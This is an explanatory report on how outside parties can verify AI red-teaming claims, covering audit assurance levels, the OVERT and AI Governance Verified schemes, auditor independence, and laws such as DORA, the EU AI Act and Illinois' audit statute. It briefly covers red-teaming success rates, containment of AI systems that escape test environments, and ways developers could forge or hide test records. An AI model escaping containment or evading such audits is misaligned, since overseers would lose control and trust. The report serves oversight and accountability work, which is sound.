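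Brundage and colleagues consider METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 one of the first audits at frontier AAL-1. METR examined the company's methods, evaluation results, deployment information and descriptions of its safeguards. Three of the paper's many authors worked at METR, so they helped classify their own employer's work. Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 engagements wouldn't count as audits under some standards in other fields.

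Real reviews may not fit a single level. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was shorter than a typical frontier AAL-1 audit, but the investigators saw far more internal material than AAL-1 requires. A relying party should consider the reviewers' access and the remaining assumptions as well as the level.

### Why the top two levels aren't ready

Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AAL-3 is at least very difficult today and that frontier AAL-4 is infeasible. One reason is that an auditor at these levels has to be confident that the company isn't withholding anything important, but a small action can have large consequences and leave little trace. For example, an employee could switch off a safety feature or carry a model out of a data center on a USB stick.

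A partial remedy is compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power to see whether enough is unaccounted for to allow a secret training run. Compute accounting would do much less to expose hidden red-team campaigns. At the GPU speed in the enclave study, ten secret campaigns of 2,000 attempts each on a small model would take about seven hours on one chip. A larger model would need more chips, but the total computation would still be tiny compared with a large training run. Their suggestion to pay whistleblowers who report hidden tests seems more useful. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

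Verifiers may also need access to secrets, as in arms control, where inspectors often need the information a country most wants to hide. An auditor who can read a model's weights could also leak them. One low-tech solution is to vet auditors thoroughly and divide the secrets among them. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs offer a high-tech alternative, once they are efficient enough for frontier models.

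The auditor also has to keep watching after the first inspection, because some changes take effect almost instantly. A company could give auditors permanent desks and the same access as its employees. US regulators already do something similar at the largest financial institutions and at nuclear power plants. Alternatively, the company could install a data diode, a one-way link that continuously sends out a small, agreed set of measurements and can't carry commands back in. An auditor could use one to check that a data center was still running the audited model, without seeing anything else.

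### Who should pay the auditor?

Most of the independence rules in the proposal are familiar from financial auditing. Lead auditors may not own shares in the company they audit, auditing firms must keep audits separate from consulting, and people moving between a developer and an auditor must wait before working on the other side. Because there are so few experts, the proposal allows some exceptions, such as letting someone who recently left a developer do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI for nonprofits and government institutes.

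An auditor should also avoid depending on any one client. In other fields, the threshold for dependence is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Staying below it is hard in an industry with so few customers. If a firm audits five developers for equal fees and has no other work, each provides 20% of its income. To get each down to 10%, the firm would have to earn as much from other work as from all five combined. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold.

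Brundage and colleagues object more fundamentally to audits paid for by the audited company, even for a fixed fee. Firms that compete for these contracts can become biased toward the client without noticing, and the group says this led to rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

Insurers could pay for audits, or regulators could run a pool of money to fund them. Business customers could contribute, as could the whole industry through a levy. Insurers look promising because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's losses are capped by the limit of its policy. If it has agreed to pay at most $50 million, a $60 million accident and a $6 billion accident cost it the same, so it has little reason to pay for an audit that distinguishes between the two risks. A levy avoids this problem.

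Brundage and colleagues concede that there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and they don't recommend one. They still require that someone other than the audited company pay for audits at frontier AAL-3, and they hoped for progress on how to arrange this by the end of 2026.

### Findings that lapse

Most certification schemes give a certificate an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues would instead tie an auditor's finding to its assumptions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it.

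Suppose an auditor confirms the firm's 2% result in March, and the developer loosens a filter on 3 April. With an ordinary attestation, the hospital would have to discover the change on its own. Under this system, the developer should tell the auditor before making the change, and if it doesn't, automated monitoring should detect the change. The hospital would then see in June that the March finding was under review.

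Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor review slowly changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, examine releases and serious incidents as they happen, and continuously monitor how the public AI service behaves.

It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system should suspend a finding. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but there is no agreement on how much an AI system has to change before it needs another audit. If every edit to the system prompt suspended the finding, customers would soon ignore the warnings, but if only a new model did, the developer could remove every safety instruction from the prompt and keep its finding. A reasonable compromise might be to repeat a small, fixed set of attacks after each change and suspend the finding if the results move by more than an agreed amount. This would take little work, though a developer that knew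 the attacks could prepare for them.

### OVERT: records from a running system

Glacis, a company that sells software for controlling AI systems, wrote the first draft of OVERT and released version 1.0 on 25 March 2026. OVERT applies when a deployed system handles a request. Suppose an employee asks the hospital's chat model for a patient's address, and a filter blocks the request. Under OVERT, the system would also create a signed record of which controls ran and the result of each. OVERT's term for this record is "receipt", but it isn't the same as a log operator's proof of registration.

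According to Glacis' *The OVERT standard for AI governance evidence*, the scheme keeps four roles separate. The standard sets the rules, and the runtime control allows or blocks each request. An attestation provider vouches for the records, and a qualified assessor checks the claims of the operator, the organization running the system. Glacis' *The OVERT conformance ladder for AI conformity assessment* describes the scheme's four conformance levels.

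| Level | What the operator does | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| OVERT AAL-1 | Declares its controls | Nobody else |
| OVERT AAL-2 | Runs the controls on live requests | Nobody else; signed records are optional |
| OVERT AAL-3 | Produces signed, linked records of decisions | A signing service, or notary, that the operator controls |
| OVERT AAL-4 | The same | A notary and an assessor, both independent of the operator |

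Taken literally, only OVERT AAL-4 satisfies the standard's own principle that whoever attests must be structurally independent of the organization it attests about. OVERT also states, "Self-attestation is not compliant." But OVERT AAL-1 is self-attestation, and at OVERT AAL-3 the operator controls the notary. Glacis describes the levels as a way to adopt the standard gradually, so the lower ones may be steps toward compliance. A buyer whose supplier claims an OVERT level should still ask whether anyone outside the company has signed anything.

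Glacis places its product at "Level 1 Core / AAL-3," with a notary that the operator controls. (Level 1 belongs to a separate OVERT scale.) It acknowledges that this falls short of the level it recommends to regulators and insurers. *We Couldn't Ship Our Own AI* (Braidwood, 2026), a March launch post, described OVERT AAL-4 as "hardware-rooted," but the company's documentation defines it by the independence of the notary and assessor. These are different requirements, because an operator could own secure hardware and still run the notary itself.

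Glacis also has a commercial interest in the standard. It has filed three provisional US patent applications on related methods, though it promises never to enforce its patents against implementations that conform to OVERT. Its *Intellectual Property Rights Policy* (2026) also states that no single company controls certification or the conformance criteria. The promise should help competitors build their own implementations, and a standard with several competing suppliers would deserve more trust than one whose author sells the best-known product.

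### Would OVERT records show how an attack went?

OVERT mainly covers controls on live requests, and Glacis treats red-teaming as a separate activity. Glacis's chief executive, Braidwood, calls red-teaming a snapshot and argues that systems also need continuous monitoring. He describes a loop in which an attack tool finds weaknesses, developers use them to train a defender model, and OVERT records show what the defender does in use.

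Braidwood released its attack tool, auto-redteam, on the same day as OVERT. In one trial, the tool sent 489 prompts to a biomedical research assistant, and 64 of them (about 13%) got past the assistant's defenses. One of OVERT's principles is that safety claims should come with confidence intervals, sample sizes and methods that an auditor can reproduce. Braidwood gives the sample size but no confidence interval. If the prompts were a random sample of some population of attacks, the 95% interval would be about 10% to 16%.

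OVERT records would give a verifier limited help with the test in the running example. Glacis' *An open receipt format for runtime assurance proof* (2026), which describes version 1.1 of June 2026, includes a sample record from an imaginary clinic with the model's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The record also shows that the system checked 14 rules, none of which was triggered, and allowed the request.

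If the firm's 2,000 attempts had produced such records, an attack that the rules missed would be recorded just like a harmless question, with no rules triggered and the request allowed, so the verifier couldn't work out the attack success rate from the records. It could use the hashes to check that the firm's transcripts were genuine, then score the transcripts itself. The records would also help it tell whether a filter or the model had stopped each attack.

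Glacis' *Your model card says you ran safety evaluations. Can you prove it?* also promises developers cryptographic evidence that their red-teaming took place, which third parties can verify. But version 0.8.1 of Glacis' Python package had only an offline mode, which signs records on the customer's own machine, and the documentation marked it as not verifiable by third parties. The mode with an outside witness was "coming soon." A buyer should therefore check which mode produced any evidence it receives.

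### AI Governance Verified: a year of evidence

Hillier, of the company Certisyn, published version 02 of AI Governance Verified in August 2026. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Hillier calls it a standard, though publication doesn't mean the IETF has approved it. The draft expires in February 2027 unless someone replaces it.

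The scheme assesses organizations that use AI as well as those that build it, so the hospital itself could be assessed. A verifier, called an issuing partner, compares the organization's claims with its records in eight areas, including its list of AI systems, access controls, logging and incident response. The partner then issues a certificate and anchors the certificate's hash in a public ledger.

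Each area receives one of three maturity levels:

- **Documented** means that policies exist and someone is responsible for them. The evidence must cover at least three months in a row.
- **Operational** means that the organization also uses its controls and keeps records of this, over at least six months.
- **Adversarial-ready** means that the controls hold up under attack, over at least twelve months. The evidence includes an attestation of red-teaming or other adversarial evaluation "where in scope."

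The last phrase matters because the draft doesn't require red-teaming in every case. An organization whose scope excludes red-teaming could apparently reach the highest level without a test. The draft also doesn't specify how to evaluate a model, so two organizations at that level could have faced very different attacks. The overall rating is the lowest of the eight area ratings unless the certificate states otherwise, so high ratings in seven areas normally can't hide a low one in the eighth.

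Hillier is more specific about containment. At the highest level, an organization that runs adversarial tests must check in real time that the system stays inside its test environment, and check any action that would reach outside systems before it takes effect. If the system escapes, the organization must record the escape as an incident, along with what the system did. At the lower levels, it only has to record what containment it used. This seems backwards, because an organization with weak controls is more likely to let a system escape.

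An issuing partner may not verify an AI system while also serving as its operator, integrator or implementing vendor. By itself, this rule would let a vendor verify a system soon after installing it. Hillier's draft also requires partners to be independent of the organization and its model suppliers, which might rule this out, but an explicit waiting period would be clearer.

Certificates last much longer under this scheme than under frontier AI auditing. A certificate covers a past period and remains a valid record of that period even if the supplier later withdraws the model. The organization needs a new certificate after certain material changes, and the partner can revoke one if it finds false evidence or an undisclosed incident. The old certificate stays in the public register, marked as replaced or revoked. This is more useful to someone investigating a past accident than to a hospital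 that wants to know whether its model is safe today.

Hillier states that the scheme addresses whether outsiders can verify how the organization governs its AI systems, not whether those systems are correct or safe. The hospital could earn the highest rating in all eight areas while using a model that gives dangerous answers, as long as the hospital's controls and records met the requirements.

### Who checks the verifiers?

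At both lower levels of frontier AI auditing, the auditor runs its own adversarial tests on the model and checks the developer's claims. Those tests also need checking, but a relying party can't hire a new verifier to check each previous one.

Schemes usually require the verifier to be accredited. Two international standards set requirements for this. ISO/IEC 17029 covers organizations that verify claims in general, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers those that certify AI management systems. A firm accredited under ISO/IEC 42006 should be able to judge whether a company has sensible procedures for managing AI, but the accreditation doesn't show that the firm can recognize a working attack on a chat model. CREST's accreditation is closer to that skill, but it is for testers rather than verifiers.

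Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a separate program for AI auditors, with a basic qualification and endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity. People without the qualification could still do limited technical work, which would help the field train newcomers. They suggest recruiting academics, including graduate students, because many already have the technical skills.

They also want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after Enron collapsed. The new body would be a nonprofit, so it could pay more than a government agency, but a government would have final approval of its standards. It could inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. To limit the influence of any one country or of the industry, several governments could appoint and remove board members, and many members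 would come from outside both AI and auditing.

The body can inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether it reaches the same conclusion, but this is expensive, so it could do so only occasionally. Suppose a firm carries out 20 audits a year and four of them are worthless. If the body repeats two at random, it has about a 37% chance of picking at least one of the four. The penalty would therefore have to be severe enough to deter a firm that expects to escape detection in most years. The PCAOB's example is also a reason for modest expectations, since Brundage and colleagues report that conflicts of interest have remained a problem in financial auditing after the reforms.

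An injured customer or investor might also sue a careless auditor. Liability gives auditors a strong reason to be thorough, but they are usually much smaller than the developers they audit. A firm that charges $500,000 for an audit could face claims for losses a thousand times larger, and might sensibly refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. A developer could also sue over an honest report that lowered its share price. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognized practices. They warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible when something goes wrong.

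### Could a verifier certify a test that never took place?

Auditors in other fields have approved false claims. Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion in cash on its balance sheet probably didn't exist, after its auditor had approved its accounts for years. Regulators can also defer too much to the companies they oversee. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification.

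All three AI schemes could produce a certificate that provides no real assurance. At frontier AAL-1, a developer could state that an outside firm had attacked its model, and an auditor might accept this because it takes most of the developer's statements at face value. An honest report would at least disclose that the auditor had relied on the developer's word.

At OVERT AAL-3, an operator that controls its own notary could invent 2,000 requests and sign records for all of them. An outside notary at OVERT AAL-4 would make the records harder to backdate. But prompts and replies never leave the operator's environment, so the notary would attest to hashes of text it hadn't seen, and only the assessor would have a chance to notice that the attacks were fake.

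AI Governance Verified has a similar weakness. Its method is deterministic, so the same claims and evidence always produce the same certificate. This prevents a partner from favoring a friend when applying the method, but forged evidence produces the same certificate as identical genuine evidence. The partner can revoke the certificate later, but only if someone discovers the forgery.

The simplest defense is to get some evidence from a source the audited company doesn't control. A financial auditor can ask a bank directly how much money a client has. Someone verifying the March test can call the testing firm, ask whether it did the work, and request its copy of the record. If the developer invented the firm or exaggerated its work, the call should reveal it. If the firm is part of the deception, the verifier will also need the access logs, payments and transcripts.

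## What does the law require: a test, an outside tester or proof?

The developer can refuse most of what a verifier asks for, including the transcripts, the access logs and the list of other campaigns, unless a contract or a law obliges it to cooperate. A law on AI testing can create four different duties:

- Someone has to attack the system, though it may be the developer's own staff.
- Someone independent of the developer has to attack it.
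- An outsider has to audit whether the developer followed certain rules, possibly without sending the model a single prompt.
- The developer has to publish evidence or file it with an authority.

A law can require a test, an outside tester or proof without requiring the other two. A developer required only to test could attack its model in-house and keep the results to itself. The clearest legal model for a verifier comes from banking, where authorities attest to tests they didn't carry out.

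### How an authority follows a bank's test

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain financial companies to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers imitate likely attackers and try to break into the live systems behind the company's most important functions. These tests cover a whole company rather than an AI model, but they could include a bank's AI system if an important function depended on it.

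The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed technical standards. They mirror TIBER-EU, a framework for such tests from the European Central Bank (ECB). For a bank, the steps are:

1. The authority notifies the bank that it must hold a test. Within three months, the bank submits a project plan and names the leader of its control team, the few employees who will manage the test in secret. The authority approves the plan, and later the team.

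2. Within six months of the notice, the bank lists all its critical functions, states which ones the test will cover and explains each omission. The bank's management approves this document, and then the authority does.

3. The bank chooses testers. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, five references, and insurance. The bank sends the evidence to the authority before signing a contract, and it can't go ahead if the authority considers the testers unqualified.

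4. An outside intelligence provider studies who might attack the bank and how. The control team's leader picks at least three scenarios, and the authority approves the provider's report.

5. The testers write a plan, which the control team and the authority approve. The attack then lasts at least 12 weeks, with weekly reports to both. Testers who get stuck can ask the control team for a "leg-up," such as access to an internal network.

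6. After the attack, the bank tells its defenders that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to submit a report, and the defenders have ten weeks to submit theirs and to replay the attack with the testers.

7. Once the authority has confirmed that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a plan for fixing the weaknesses.

A bank that used all the time each deadline allowed would take about 60 weeks, assuming a typical four weeks for the intelligence work and the minimum 12 for the attack. Hiring testers, writing the plan and waiting for approvals could add to this.

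The defenders' report is a useful check on the testers. For each attack step that the testers describe, the defenders list what they detected and the matching log entries. The authority therefore receives two accounts of the same attack, one of them from people who didn't know at the time that it was a test. The comparison is limited because a skilled attacker may leave nothing in the logs and both sides work for the bank. For a similar check on the chat model, the developer's abuse-monitoring staff could report what they saw in March, without being told beforehand which accounts belonged to the testing firm.

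DORA lets some companies use their own staff as testers, but they must hire outsiders for every third test. Banks that EU law classifies as significant must always use outsiders.

### What the authority signs

Under DORA, the authority attests that the test met the requirements "as evidenced in the documentation." The template in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) lists eight kinds of document that the authority has examined, from the first project papers to the plan for repairs. It also records the functions the test covered, any it was meant to cover but didn't, the length of the attack in days, and whether the bank used in-house testers.

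The attestation doesn't include the result. A bank gets the same form whether its testers reached every target or none, although the authority sees the findings in the other documents.

The attestation is good evidence for the claims about the system, the tester and the protocol, because the authority approved all three before the attack began. It is less precise about when the attack took place. In the template, the test starts with the authority's notice and ends when the bank delivers its summary, so a reader might learn that a test ran from February 2026 to April 2027 and included 90 days of attacks, but not which 90 days.

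The authority may also see less than the list of documents suggests. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the testers' report covers the attack in technical detail, but the European Commission's standards let the authority's test managers ask for a version without sensitive information, which includes anything an attacker could readily use. That version protects the bank if the authority's files leak, but an authority that asks for it has to rely more on its weekly contact with the testers.

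One line of the template also cites the wrong article. The line is for recording whether the bank used an exception that lets it hire testers who miss some of the criteria. It cites Article 5(3) of the standards, but Article 5 has only two paragraphs, and the exception is in Article 7(2). The European Commission's annex has the same wrong number, so an authority that fills in the form as written will attest to the use of a nonexistent provision.

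### Why other authorities accept it

Under DORA, the purpose of the attestation is to let authorities recognize each other's tests. Otherwise, a bank that operates in five countries could face five tests of the same systems.

They have better reasons to do this than a signature, because they all work under the same rules and the lead authority chooses which authorities in other countries to involve and informs them. Those authorities then have 20 working days to ask to observe the test or to assign their own test manager. Observers receive the scope, the summary, the repair plan and the attestation.

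The ECB's *Guidance for the TIBER-EU Test Summary Report* (2020) says an authority should consider the summary and the attestation, to avoid requiring another test immediately. This encourages authorities to recognise the earlier test but leaves them free to order a new one if they have doubts.

The public gets much less information, and a bank's customers have no right under these rules to see even the attestation. Banks run these tests under code names and restrict information to people who need it. The standards forbid testers to disclose results without authorization and require them to dispose of their data securely, but set no minimum period for keeping the full record.

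An AI authority could work in much the same way. It would have vetted the testing firm, approved the 200 harmful requests before March, and followed the attacks week by week. It would need enough skilled staff to assign a test manager and an alternate to every test, as DORA's authorities must. No AI law in Europe or the United States sets up anything like this.

### The EU AI Act: a duty to test, with outsiders under the Code

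Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing." The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Article 55 doesn't require an outside tester. The Act's list of technical documents mentions "internal and/or external" adversarial testing, so a developer can do all the testing itself. The developer must keep the documents up to date and give them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request, but doesn't have to publish them.

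The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission received from independent experts in July 2025. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to evaluate their riskiest models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them too. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found no one qualified. The Code's example of a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no one qualified must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

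The second exception could matter a lot because so few people do this work. It also depends on what "qualified" means, which made the Commission's workshop on that question important. A strict definition would keep out weak testers but give developers more chances to say they couldn't find a qualified one.

The Code also requires the developer's report to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation, which the AI Office can check. If 1% of the scores in the March test were wrong, five random samples would have only about a 5% chance of including an error. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need to do so to learn much about the scoring.

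Article 92 gives the Commission a stronger power, which no private verifier has. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through the model's interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission can use this power when the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. Its powers to enforce these duties began in August 2026. Such an evaluation could show that a developer's reported results were implausible, but unless the developer had kept the March version, the Commission would be testing a different model.

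### Illinois: an audit against the developer's own policy

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to law firm DLA Piper's briefing *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The bill, SB 315, had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," a policy describing how it manages catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, each must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

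The auditor checks whether the developer followed a framework that the developer wrote itself. The Act requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require adversarial testing or set a minimum amount of outside work.

Suppose the developer of the chat model promises in its framework to have an outside firm attack each new model, and to release the model only if the attack success rate on weapons questions is below 3%. The auditor would have to check both promises, probably by reading the firm's contract, the firm's report and the release decision. Another developer might promise only to consider outside testing where appropriate. Its auditor could find that the developer had complied fully even if no outsider had attacked its model.

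This gives developers a reason to promise less. The Act partly counters that by requiring them to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification. Outsiders would therefore see a company withdraw a promise, but they might not notice if it had decided never to make one.

Many of the hospital's worries, such as a model giving one patient dangerous advice, also fall outside the Act. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

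The rules for auditors resemble those in the voluntary standards for testers. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An audit firm could meet this requirement by hiring consultants.

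CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that state senator John Curran complained in committee that an early version would have let his next-door neighbor be an auditor. Amendments then added detail on who could conduct audits. A representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would be making highly subjective judgments without national standards or certifications. The objection has some merit, because the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," which barely exist for AI safety. But auditors don't need a national standard to judge whether a company kept a specific promise, so the problem is worst where a company's framework is vague.

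The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

The report must describe the auditor's methods, the kinds of information it reviewed, its conflicts of interest and any material departures from the rules. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

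State officials also receive the redacted copy. DLA Piper points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the full report. But another provision exempts full reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

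The first audits may reveal little about how developers behave, because the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day. An auditor who started work in January 2028 would have almost no period of compliance to examine.

### California, New York and the bills that would go further

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports and to report serious incidents to the state. Advocates wanted both laws to require audits, but neither law kept that provision, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

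These are mainly disclosure laws. Cooley (2026), another law firm, contrasts their focus on disclosure with Illinois' independent verification. California, like Illinois, requires large developers to summarize how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but a developer that involved none could comply by saying so.

Disclosure can still help a verifier, because it commits the developer to specific claims that can be shown to be false. Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith. According to DLA Piper, all three states allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, and Illinois and New York allow up to $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. California and Illinois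 also protect whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report a test campaign that a developer never disclosed.

Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. As introduced, SB 813 would have let private bodies, approved by the state's attorney general, certify AI developers that volunteered, giving them some protection in lawsuits. The bill left much of the method to those bodies, so the amount of testing would have depended on which plans the attorney general approved. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct and a way to report misconduct, but wouldn't have required any developer to commission a red-team test. Neither bill had made third-party audits mandatory by late July 2026, when DLA Piper described Illinois as having the only US AI law that requires them.

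A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act," would require large developers to hire independent verification organizations licensed by the federal government. A Virginia law, SB 384, only requires officials to study whether such a system would work.

### Promises without a law

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 lets the six companies that signed it choose between an outside auditor and an outside evaluator. An evaluator would normally test a model, while an auditor might only check whether a company had followed its own procedures. No law enforces the accord, and the Associated Press reported that President Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police."

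Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force." None of the companies seems to have announced an auditor yet, though the accord was only about a week old at that point.

Earlier in September, Anthropic and OpenAI had made a different promise: to let third-party evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could watch tests as they happen and might hear about testing campaigns that never reach a report. How much they can verify will depend on their contracts, and neither company appears to have published one. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for that kind of openness in its letter on embedded evaluators, but can't compel it.

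Illinois law could give these promises some legal force. If a developer writes into its framework that embedded evaluators will examine each new model, then from 2028 its auditor will have to check whether they did. The accord probably can't replace the Illinois audit. The state can accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules only if that document requires independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

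### Does any of these rules protect the test record?

| Rule | Must anyone attack the system? | Must the tester be an outsider? | Who checks compliance? | Where does the evidence go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Yes | At least every third test; always for significant banks | The authority, throughout the test | To authorities, in confidence |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | No | The Commission, which can also test | To the AI Office on request |
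| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes, with two exceptions | The AI Office | To the AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Illinois | Only if the framework promises it | Only if the framework promises it | An outside auditor, from 2028 | Redacted audit report to the state and the public |
| California and New York | Only if the framework promises it | Only if the framework promises it | The state; no outside audit | Public framework and transparency report |

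None of these rules requires anyone to publish a full test record, which is reasonable when the record contains working attacks. They also don't require a tamper-evident record, so a developer could comply with every rule in the table without registering a statement in a verifiable log or publishing a hash.

This matters least under DORA, because the authority receives reports during the test and a tester would find it hard to change the account afterwards. It matters more under the AI Act and in Illinois, where officials or auditors may first see the documents months after a test. If someone had altered the transcripts in the meantime, neither law would have provided the verifier with an earlier copy for comparison.

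Illinois law comes close to requiring proof in two places. It requires large developers to put their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims," but that format doesn't show whether a summary is true. It also requires the lead auditor to sign the audit report. A digital signature would expose later changes to the report, and if it covered a salted hash of each passage, the developer could still redact passages without invalidating the signature.

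A smaller amendment would require the auditor to publish a hash of the full report on the day it signs, and developers to publish a hash of each test record they cite in a transparency report. This would cost almost nothing and reveal no attacks. The state's emergency management agency must report on the Act by January 2029 and can recommend changes then.
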